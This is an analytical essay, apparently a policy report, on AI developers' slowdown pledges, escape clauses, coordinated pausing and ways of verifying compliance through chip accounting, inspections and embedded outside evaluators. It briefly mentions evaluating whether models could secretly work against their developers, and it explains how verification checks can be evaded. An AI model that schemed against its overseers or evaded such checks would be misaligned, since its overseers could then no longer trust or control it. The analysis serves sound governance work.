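A pledge by AI developers raises the same question about depth, which outsiders will find harder to answer than for a tariff. If every leading developer adopted Anthropic's 14-day wait, most would probably comply, because complying would require so little of them. A longer delay would be deeper only if it made training start later than originally planned, and outsiders would not know the original date, as with Anthropic's postponed run.

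## Conditions and exits in treaties and AI pledges

A government or company that doubts its partners can still sign an agreement if it limits what it promises. It can promise to act only if certain things happen, leave open what it will do, or add an escape clause that lets it leave or loosen its obligation under stated conditions. Such a clause makes signing safer because the party loses less if its partner cheats, but it also weakens the promise because the partner can't be sure when the party will use it.

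Both effects appear in the developers' assurance game, where A needs to be two-thirds confident that B will hold back. Suppose an escape clause lets A resume training as soon as it sees B racing, so that holding back alone brings A 1 instead of 0. A then needs only 50 percent confidence in B. But B has the same clause and might use it by mistake or on a pretext. If there is a one-in-four chance that this ends the slowdown although both complied, joint restraint is worth 3.5 instead of 4, and A again needs 67 percent confidence. The clause has then gained the parties nothing. (B's exit would also reduce what A can gain by racing, which this calculation ignores.)

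An escape clause is worth having only if honest parties will rarely trigger it. How often they trigger it depends on its wording and on what each side can observe.

### Treaties that leave the answer open

Most alliances contain some limit of this kind. In *Constructing International Security*, Benson counts 259 alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter threats to an ally. In 74 of them, members promised to defend the ally no matter what. Another 139 applied only if an outsider started the conflict, as Italy's duty to Germany did. The remaining 46 were ambiguous, meaning members had no automatic obligation to intervene.

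Benson attributes much of this variety to moral hazard, which arises when someone behaves more aggressively because others bear part of the risk. A state that is sure of its patron's help may provoke its enemy to win concessions. The patron therefore wants both to deter the enemy and to restrain the ally, but a firm promise only deters the enemy.

The American treaty with Chiang Kai-shek in December 1954 shows one solution. The United States agreed to defend Taiwan, the nearby Pescadores, and "such other territories as may be determined by mutual agreement". That phrase left it unclear whether the United States would defend Quemoy and the other offshore islands. Dulles called the strategy "deterrence by uncertainty". A promise to defend the islands only if the communists attacked first would have been clearer but hard to apply. The islands lay a few miles from the mainland and both sides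 skirmished around them, so Washington would have struggled to tell who had started a fight.

Doubt about whether a patron will intervene can restrain both its ally and a potential attacker. Suppose the attacker gains 10 if the patron stays out and loses 20 if it intervenes. The ally gains 10 by provoking a fight that the patron joins, and loses 15 if the patron stays out. The attacker can expect no gain from attacking if the chance of intervention is at least a third, and the ally can expect no gain from provoking a fight if that chance is at most 60 percent. Any chance in between deters both, whereas certain support would encourage the ally to provoke a fight.

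This solution fails if the attacker wants the territory badly enough. If conquest is worth 40, the chance of intervention must be at least two-thirds to deter an attack, and at that level the ally will provoke one. A conditional promise can still work if the patron correctly judges who started the fight at least two-thirds of the time. The attacker then faces at least a two-thirds chance of intervention, while an ally that provokes a war has at most a one-third chance of help. Ambiguity is therefore useful mainly when the patron can't reliably tell who is at fault.

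Schelling criticised the treatment of Quemoy for the opposite reason, arguing that any loophole the enemy can see weakens the threat. Many historians similarly blame Britain's vague commitments to France and Russia for helping to bring on war in 1914. Benson replies that Schelling's theory leaves out how the ally reacts to a firm promise. His reply is good in principle, since certain support is the best policy in the example above only if the patron has no ally to restrain. The crisis itself is harder to interpret, because the communists attacked some of the islands the treaty left in doubt but not Formosa, which it clearly covered.

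Encouraging an ally may also have benefits. Benson (2013) argues that an aggressor may leave a state alone if outside support makes that state more willing to fight back. If so, a patron that stays vague to restrain its ally may lose some deterrence.

AI developers can't justify vague pledges as a way to restrain a protected ally, because they have none. A rival might exploit a clear promise to hold back, but attaching a clear condition to the promise guards against that better than vagueness does, as long as others can see whether the condition has been met.

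### Writing for a partner with a bad record

States can also add protection to a treaty. Mattes, in *Reputation, Symmetry, and Alliance Design*, argues that when a prospective member has broken alliances before, the signatories should be more willing to pay for provisions that make the new one reliable. She considers three:

- Greater precision about when the obligations apply leaves a reluctant ally fewer excuses.
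- Issue linkage joins the alliance to another bargain, such as a trade deal, so that an ally that deserts can lose both.
- Permanent joint institutions, such as a shared command, let members watch each other prepare.

She expects this mostly in symmetric alliances, where members have similar power and rely on each other's support. A great power that protects a small state presumably loses less if the small state fails to help, so it has less reason to take on the burden of safeguards. By this reasoning, the leading AI developers should want such provisions from one another, because they are close in capability and each would suffer if another broke an agreement to slow down.

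*Crafting Commitment*, Leppo's dissertation on alliance design, treats precision and joint institutions as tools for managing the fears of abandonment and entrapment. A precise trigger seems better suited to preventing entrapment, because the ally knows which wars it will have to fight alone. Joint institutions seem better suited to easing the fear of abandonment. A treaty can contain both, so a state doesn't have to accept more of one risk to reduce the other.

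States with unreliable partners tend to sign extra alliances, which give them some protection outside the treaty. Potential attackers can see these alliances, and Narang and LeVeck think this may explain why unreliable partners don't lead to many more disputes.

All these provisions have drawbacks for governments, which may refuse the most binding ones. Schelling's advice for maximum credibility was "to leave as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". Reiter thinks governments do the reverse because they fear being drawn into the wrong war. Benson's figures partly support him, since 185 of the 259 alliances had a condition or an ambiguity. The other 74 may also leave room for discretion, because a treaty can promise help in every case and still let each member decide how much to send, as NATO's Article 5 does.

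If governments keep their options open because they fear a terrible mistake, developers might accept tighter terms for a short delay than for a long one. A developer can probably recover from wrongly delaying for six weeks, but it may not recover from wrongly stopping for two years, so it will want a way out of the longer commitment.

### Four pledges and their exits

Frontier AI developers have made several public pledges about dangerous models. Four of them show how the exits have changed.

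| Pledge | Main promise | Way out | Who judges compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | Not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above a threshold | Each company sets its own threshold | The company |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | To put safeguards on highly capable models | A rival releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group |
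| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026 | To publish safety plans and risk reports, with a much narrower promise to pause | Anthropic lacks a significant lead | Anthropic |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | To set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | None in writing, but the whole pledge is voluntary | An auditor the company hires and a committee of its own board |

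None of the four pledges sets a penalty. A company that breaks one risks damage to its reputation, and perhaps legal trouble if it misled customers or investors.

Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to say in it what level of risk would be intolerable. The companies also agreed that, in the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. A company that doesn't want to stop can weaken this condition by setting a high threshold or defining it loosely. The promises were also separate, so one company's breach did not release the others, but a company that complied had no assurance that its rivals would.

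OpenAI's clause does depend on its rivals' actions. Its framework promises the public safeguards against particular kinds of danger, such as help with biological weapons. When a model reaches the "High" capability level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release. At the "Critical" level, it needs them during development too. But if OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model at one of these levels without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own. It must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

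This escape clause is fairly careful. Only something a rival has already done can trigger it, so fear of being overtaken isn't enough, and OpenAI must announce the change, which lets others object. Its main weakness is that OpenAI judges whether the conditions hold.

Anthropic widened the exits from its safety commitments between 2023 and 2026. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. It could loosen these rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was passing a danger threshold without equivalent measures. It would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the American government to act. In February 2026, as Semafor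 reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped its pledge to pause whenever it was without adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The 2024 wording gave rivals some influence, because they could hold Anthropic to its promise by taking precautions themselves. A condition that depends only on Anthropic's lead doesn't let them do this, because a careful rival a month behind would release Anthropic from the promise just as a careless one would. If every developer adopted the same condition, it could restrain only a clear leader, so it would restrain nobody in a close race.

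One argument for the change is that if Anthropic would not have stopped while its rivals went on, the old pledge misled people, and removing it gave them a more accurate idea of what to expect. Anthropic could also still show restraint without the pledge, and did so when it delayed a training run nine months later. But a rival deciding in the spring whether to hold back could not have counted on that delay.

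### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House obtained a pledge from six companies at once. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, Trump signed it with Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, and the chief executives of Google, Meta and Nvidia. It fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its wording, in which each company agrees to four layers of control:

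- It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure that they don't hack into other systems.
- An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure that the company acts on them.

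These duties apply to frontier models from the start, so they have no trigger in the usual sense, and they don't depend on what rivals do. The companies declared that they would carry out the duties whether or not the law required it, so a company can't cite a careless rival or the absence of a law as a reason to stop. In that respect the Accord is firmer than OpenAI's clause.

It is also much less demanding. The four layers don't require a company to delay or withdraw a model that fails an audit. The company must fix "any issues", but the Accord doesn't define an issue or set a deadline. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) points out that many developers already have internal safety teams. By Downs's test of depth, those companies gave up little by signing that part of the Accord.

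The outside audit is more demanding, but its value depends on details that the signatories left open. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the document neither names the auditors nor sets technical standards for their tests. It also has no penalties, and no federal agency supervises compliance. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. One company could therefore pass after a week of light testing, and another after months of attempts to break its safeguards. The auditors' reports go to each company's own board, and the four layers include no duty to show them to rivals, so a developer may learn little from them about whether its rivals are being careful.

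Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding", though there is no formal way to enforce it. According to Crowell & Moring, the Accord says only that turning its steps into law may make sense over time.

Officials and the six companies met again on 3 December and set some dates, which CNA reported from a White House statement. (The statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI.)

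| Date | Step | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | The companies "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | The companies "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The signatories "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | The companies "will aim" to do so |

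The dates improve the pledge because people can check on 1 January whether a company has announced an auditor, which they couldn't do for a claim that its controls were "robust". The board review is the weakest step because its end-of-January date is only an aim. A company whose committee hasn't met by then can say it never promised a meeting by that day.

The order is also awkward because the companies have to hire their auditors at least a month before the deadline for setting minimum standards for the controls the auditors will assess. Early hiring could help if the auditors contribute to the standards. Otherwise, each company will set the standards after choosing the auditor that will apply them.

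### How far companies kept earlier pledges

The Accord resembles the voluntary safety commitments that the Biden administration obtained from leading technology companies in July and September 2023. Those commitments covered matters such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 signatories on eight commitments. They wrote a detailed rubric for each commitment and awarded points for what a company had publicly disclosed.

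OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average score was a little over 50 percent. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, which can differ from compliance. A company may guard its weights well but publish nothing about how, partly because the details would help a thief, and so score zero for a promise it kept. A company with a good communications team might score better than it deserves. The scores still fairly measure what a distrustful rival could find out, which is almost nothing about security.

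Of the 20 companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments, 12 had published a safety framework, according to the evaluator METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored those 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored only 52 percent.

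A low score here shows how little a company could do and still claim to have kept its word. It doesn't mean the company broke a promise, because the companies had not agreed to these criteria.

Loose wording also makes it hard to prove a breach. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025, labelled it experimental, and published safety information about it only weeks later. TIME reported that August that 60 British lawmakers had accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them. The two sides could disagree partly because the commitments didn't specify when a public trial counts as deployment, and no referee had the authority to decide.

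The companies will probably have a better record of meeting the first deadlines under the White House Accord, because announcing a team and an auditor is easy. Doing so would show that they can act on time, but it would be weak evidence that they would keep an expensive promise to stop.

### When one defector releases everyone

Supporters of clauses tied to rivals' conduct can appeal to the logic of repeated games. Under such a clause, a developer that cheats faces the threat that others will race in return, a threat that an unconditional promise would remove. The clause also gives a cautious developer some protection, without which it might not sign at all.

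Critics can answer that the threat works only on developers it would hurt. Some developers will break the rules anyway, perhaps because they expect a permanent lead, never joined the agreement, or lost control of a model by accident. The clause doesn't deter them, but it still releases everyone else.

Suppose five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance per year of a breach that no threat could prevent. If one breach releases everybody, the slowdown has a 59 percent chance of lasting the year. If it takes two breaches, the chance rises to 92 percent. But then each developer knows that it could be the first to cheat without ending the slowdown, so the developers would need some other way to punish a single breach.

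The clause can punish a rival or merely excuse the developers it releases, depending on what those developers do next. Resuming a training run hurts a rival that hoped to get ahead. Lowering safeguards, which OpenAI's clause allows, hurts the rival much less. It may let OpenAI sell a more useful product, but most of the added danger falls on the public. The clause is therefore a poor deterrent, even if it reasonably protects OpenAI.

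OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the offender limits the damage, because it stops companies from using the clause to undercut each other. But they could all still lower their protections to just above the level of the most careless developer.

The condition about overall risk is less reassuring when several companies have it. Suppose a reckless release creates a 10 percent chance of disaster, and each further company that relaxes its safeguards adds 2 percentage points. Each of four companies might sincerely conclude that 2 points is not a meaningful increase, but together they would raise the chance from 10 to 18 percent. A better clause would require each company to take into account what others in the same position are likely to do.

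Conditional pledges therefore seem worth having among developers that can see one another's breaches and would suffer from the response. A breach should release the other developers only in proportion to its severity, and only until the offender complies again. The conditions in OpenAI's clause do not require it to restore its safeguards once the rival has improved its own. If an outsider was going to race anyway, the members may do better to keep most of their restraint than to abandon the agreement.

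### Coordinated pausing

A joint pledge can also respond to danger in the opposite way, so that one developer's unsafe model makes the others stop. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed such a scheme in 2023. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
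2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. The developer and any outside experts contain the model, find out why it failed, and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that started the pause.

A pause would cover training, new releases and the publication of related research. Developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use, but they can't do this for models they have made freely available to download.

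The trigger differs from those in the company policies. Under OpenAI's clause, a rival's dangerous release can loosen OpenAI's obligations, whereas here one company's dangerous discovery creates obligations for all of them. The company that reports the discovery falls less far behind because its competitors have to stop too. That should make developers more willing to report bad results, although they must trust each other to respond.

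Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who makes the developers comply.

| Version | Who monitors the pause | What happens after a breach | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Whistleblowers and the public | Public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers | Contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | Depends on the contract | The auditor |
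| Pausing requirements | A regulator | Administrative fines | The regulator |

They prefer any of the other versions to the voluntary one, in which a developer can design tests that its own models will pass. They consider the mutual auditor especially promising because it would apply the same tests to everyone and could use its access to the models to check compliance to some extent.

A contract is better than a bare promise, but a developer can still refuse to pause and pay the penalty. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a developer that races while the other side holds back gains 1 more than if it had also held back. If there is a 40 percent chance of proving a breach, the fine must exceed 2.5 to deter it. If a breakthrough then raises the payoff from racing alone from 5 to 9, the extra gain rises to 5 and the fine must exceed 12.5. A fixed fine that deters cheating in an ordinary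 year may therefore be worth paying in the year when a pause matters most. Alaga and Schuett expect that refusing to pause would also severely damage a company's reputation.

The scheme could also lead to deliberate false alarms. If several auditors can each start a pause, a developer that has fallen behind may want one of them to do so to give it time to catch up. This would work best if the pause covered the leader's models but let the laggard continue with weaker ones. Using a single auditor makes this harder, but gives one organisation the power to cost companies billions of dollars. Companies may not accept that if the auditor's tests involve much subjective judgement.

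Alaga and Schuett leave out the hardest parts of the wording, namely how dangerous a capability must be to start a pause and when two models count as similar. A low threshold would cause needless pauses and give companies a reason to leave, while a high one might miss the model that the scheme exists to stop. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but those who agreed could have had very different thresholds in mind.

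*Response to Coordinated pausing*, a reply on LessWrong, finds the case for the scheme solid but argues for more discussion of its weaknesses and feasibility. Developers afraid of falling behind would need a clearer account of what they gain. Part of the answer may be to make pausing less disruptive. Alaga and Schuett mention that companies can plan other uses for idle computers and avoid promising release dates. Antitrust law is another obstacle, and Lawfare notes that the legal risk depends on how much commitment the scheme requires.

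Each signatory of the White House Accord has already agreed to hire an outside auditor, which is one part of this design. To turn the accord into a conditional pledge to pause, the companies would also have to agree on a common test, let an auditor tell the other signatories when a model fails, and promise to stop work on similar models until the auditor is satisfied. The 3 December milestones include none of these steps.

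## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Retaliation deters a breach only if somebody notices it in time. Letting inspectors in would make cheating easy to notice, yet states rarely agree to limit their arms at all. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. For example, an inspector who checks that a military base holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack it.

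A deal therefore works only if inspection is likely enough to detect cheating that the inspected state complies. Inspection must also reveal little enough that the inspecting state would rather keep the deal than break it and exploit what it has learned. If no level of inspection does both, the states go on arming, even though both would prefer a deal.

An example with made-up numbers shows how this happens in their model. State A inspects, and state B might arm. Peace is worth 10 to the two states together. Without a deal, they expect an arms race or a war, which would leave A with 4.5 and B with 4. A deal therefore saves 1.5, and A can offer all of it to B as a reward for not arming. A secret attempt to arm reduces B's payoff by 0.1 and has a 20 percent chance of success. Success would leave B with 8, which is 4 more than it gets without a deal. At a discount factor of 0.9, B's temptation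 to arm is 0.9 × 0.2 × 4 − 0.1 = 0.62.

B loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because A then sees the new weapons, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. If A detects a failed attempt with probability t, B's expected loss from cheating is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8t) × 1.5. B complies if t is at least about 0.32. Suppose A has a 20 percent chance of detecting a failed attempt with spies alone, and would have a 90 percent chance with inspectors.

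Inspectors would solve the problem if they learned only whether B was complying. But suppose they also discover where B's defences are weak, so that A could now get 5.5 by attacking. A won't accept less than 5.5 in a deal, which leaves only 0.5 to reward B. Even if detection were certain, B would lose only 0.45 by cheating, which is less than 0.62, so the deal fails even with inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three contexts that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections it allowed never convinced other governments that its weapons programmes had ended. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted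 on them to monitor Germany. During the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each superpower could monitor for itself.

Their account of the naval treaties is less convincing. They say that limits on building capital ships worked because states could check compliance through espionage. But Downs and his co-authors pointed out that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's naval violations. Perhaps spies could count battleships more easily than they could estimate the weight of smaller vessels.

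### What an inspector of AI could take home

An AI developer has at least three things to hide. Its model weights are the most valuable, because a thief who copies them has the model. Its algorithms and training methods would help a rival catch up, and the location of its computers would help an enemy sabotage or bomb them. An inspector with access to the weights might be able to take them away, a risk that doesn't arise when an arms inspector looks at a missile.

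AI also has civilian uses that nobody wants to prohibit. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes this as a general dilemma for arms control, since almost all technology has both military and civilian uses. The chips used to answer customers' questions can also be used to train the next model, so inspectors need some evidence of what the chips are doing as well as a count of them. That evidence is much closer to the developer's secrets than the count is.

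The trade-off may be less severe for software than for military bases. A computer can run an agreed test on a model and report only the result, whereas an inspector can't forget the layout of a base. Some chips already have a protected area that could run only code both sides have approved, while hiding the model from the tester and the test from the developer. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect simple versions of this to be available soon, but warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced government.

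### Accounting for chips

Verification means gathering evidence that an agreement is being kept. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must confirm both that the declared uses of computing power are what the owner claims and that there are no undeclared uses. The report, a RAND working paper without formal peer review, concerns projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

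The simplest proposal is for inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments allowed the visits. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and a covert building may be hard to find. The method misses smuggled chips and any that were never declared. The host also has to show foreign inspectors where its computers are.

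Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check how the owner has used them. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. A forbidden training run would need 5 million. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 18 million of those hours, the remaining 3.6 million are too few for a violation.

The argument is weaker than it looks because three such data centres would together have 10.8 million unexplained chip-hours, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. A new method that halved the computing needed would also let the forbidden run fit into one site's unexplained hours. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

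### Running the work again

A verifier can confirm a declared use by repeating part of it. The developer keeps a record of its training run, including saved copies of the model. The verifier picks some segments at random, runs them again and compares the results with the record. Suppose the record has 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats 20. If 100 segments are false, the chance of picking at least one of them is about 88 percent. If only 10 are false, the chance falls to 18 percent.

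A false segment may still pass the test, because a developer might design data or code to fool it, and even an honest developer's computations don't always give exactly the same result when repeated. The verifier also needs the real code and data, so both sides have to trust the computers that repeat the work. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

### Building the check into the machines

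Chips could produce the records themselves. Baker and colleagues consider features built into a chip the most revealing technical method, since they could log everything the chip does. But both sides would have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, one of which may well be in the rival's country. Owners might also have to replace chips that aren't secure enough.

A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server gets a reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a signal, the reply must come from within 1,500 kilometres. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so anyone who extracts the key can fake the location by answering from somewhere else.

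Separate devices would avoid some of these problems because both sides could vet them before installation. Network taps would intercept the data passing between chips to check it against the declared work. Sensors would measure something like electricity use to estimate the total computing done, which inspectors would compare with the sum of the declared jobs. Power use alone probably can't show whether a determined government is training a model or serving customers.

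Some designs put a secure processor next to each chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it communicates with. According to Scher and Thiergart, engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

They also like a cruder method that requires no access to code. Inspectors would let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. The slow connections could carry text to customers, but not the constant exchange of updates in a large training run. Inspectors would need to check only the connections, which largely avoids exposing the developer's secrets. However, this method can't stop dangerous work that fits within one group.

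### Asking people

Employees know things that no sensor records, such as why a training run started or what a research team is trying to achieve. Inspectors could interview employees, who could also report violations confidentially through a protected channel. Both methods can cover almost any rule, and neither needs new technology. They fail if only a few loyal people know about the violation and lie well. Whistleblowers also need protection from their own government, which is hard to provide if that government is cheating.

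National intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages and look for unreported data centres from space without anyone's permission. But other countries can't easily check what an agency claims to have found, and Coe and Vaynman note that revealing evidence of cheating can make the next violation harder to detect. A government may therefore know about a breach but be unable to convince the other parties.

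| Method | What the inspected side must trust | What the inspecting side must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Inspectors won't pass on what else they see | The owner declared every chip | Could start now, given access |
| Features inside chips | The maker left no back door | Nobody has altered the chip or taken its key | Some features are common, but not secure enough |
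| Taps on the network | The device leaks nothing | The device sees all the traffic | Needs development |
| Sensors and repeated work | The shared computers keep secrets | Readings and records are genuine | Unsolved technical problems |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Questions stay within the agreed scope | Somebody who knows will talk | Little preparation needed |
| National intelligence | Nothing, since it needs no consent | Its own agencies | In use already |

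Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address every problem they identified, but they expect the technical methods to remain open to evasion until there is substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic. They think governments could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, because inspectors with more access can often do without the missing technology. Coe and Vaynman's theory should make us doubt that remedy, since more access also exposes more secrets.

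Money is probably not the main obstacle. Coe and Vaynman treat the cost of monitoring as negligible compared with the cost of arming, although replacing large numbers of chips would cost far more than sending inspectors. Political will may matter more. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the two sides must be open to a deal before anyone can seriously consider how to enforce it. Scher and Thiergart assume that both sides are willing, but add that good verification could itself encourage an agreement. Vaynman's 2026 book finds that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

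### When two checks share a blind spot

Every method misses something, so Baker and colleagues recommend combining six layers: on-chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Combining them helps less if they miss the same things.

Suppose interviews and a whistleblower programme each catch a violation with probability 0.5. If the two are independent, both miss it with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so at least one catches it with probability 0.75. Six independent checks of this quality would catch 98 percent of violations.

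Now suppose that in 40 percent of violations only a small, loyal team knows, and neither check can catch those violations. Each check still catches half of all violations if it catches five-sixths of the rest, because 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5. Together the two checks miss 1/36 of the rest, so they catch about 58 percent of all violations (0.6 × 35/36 ≈ 0.58). Adding four more checks that can't catch the small-team violations either could raise this to 60 percent at most.

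A check that works differently adds more. If network taps caught half of the loyal team's violations and nothing else, they would raise the total from 0.58 to 0.78. Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", which seems fair for taps and interviews but less so for interviews and whistleblowers, since both depend on people's loyalty.

Extra checks, like extra members, also bring more false alarms, so the parties need a rule for weighing conflicting results. Without one, a false alarm could end the slowdown.

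### Evaluators inside the companies

The methods above are mostly designed for governments that expect each other to cheat. AI companies have started with a much simpler method, letting a third party look inside and report what it finds. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. He called this the key step in making promises to slow down verifiable, and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for others. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

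This arrangement separates the people who see the secrets from those who need reassurance. OpenAI doesn't have to see Anthropic's code if it trusts an evaluator that has seen it. Everyone must then trust the evaluator to keep the secrets and report honestly.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had begun work under these terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR can say publicly whether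 it thinks they were justified.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi calls them credible partners but says their access is nothing like an employee's. They can't use the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
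| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to model architecture; some redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; restrictions on publishing what staff say |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
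| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of the company's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of the four OpenAI projects checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the arrangement a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented it as a way to meet the auditing promise in the White House Accord and described it as a first phase, so the terms may improve. But a rival would learn little from these first assessments about whether OpenAI is keeping to a slowdown.

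### Redactions and independence

METR's first weeks inside Anthropic show how hard it is to reassure outsiders without revealing secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

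There was a legitimate reason to withhold the evidence, because publishing a better research method would speed up the race. But the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a rival that can't see it has to rely on METR's judgement. METR did at least list the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

METR's record gives some grounds for that reliance. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, which an evaluator anxious to please Anthropic would be unlikely to say. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in 2025, it judged the redactions justified on balance. But it had to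 assume that many of the company's answers were in good faith, and it warned that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

Evaluators can leak secrets too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. A single evaluator that works inside several companies can apply the same standard to all of them, but a thief could then get those companies' secrets by breaking into one organisation.

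Other objections concern money. Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and will pay for its work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that no evaluator should have other significant business with the company it assesses. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. A nonprofit with its own funding meets that standard more easily, though the companies still choose which evaluators get access.

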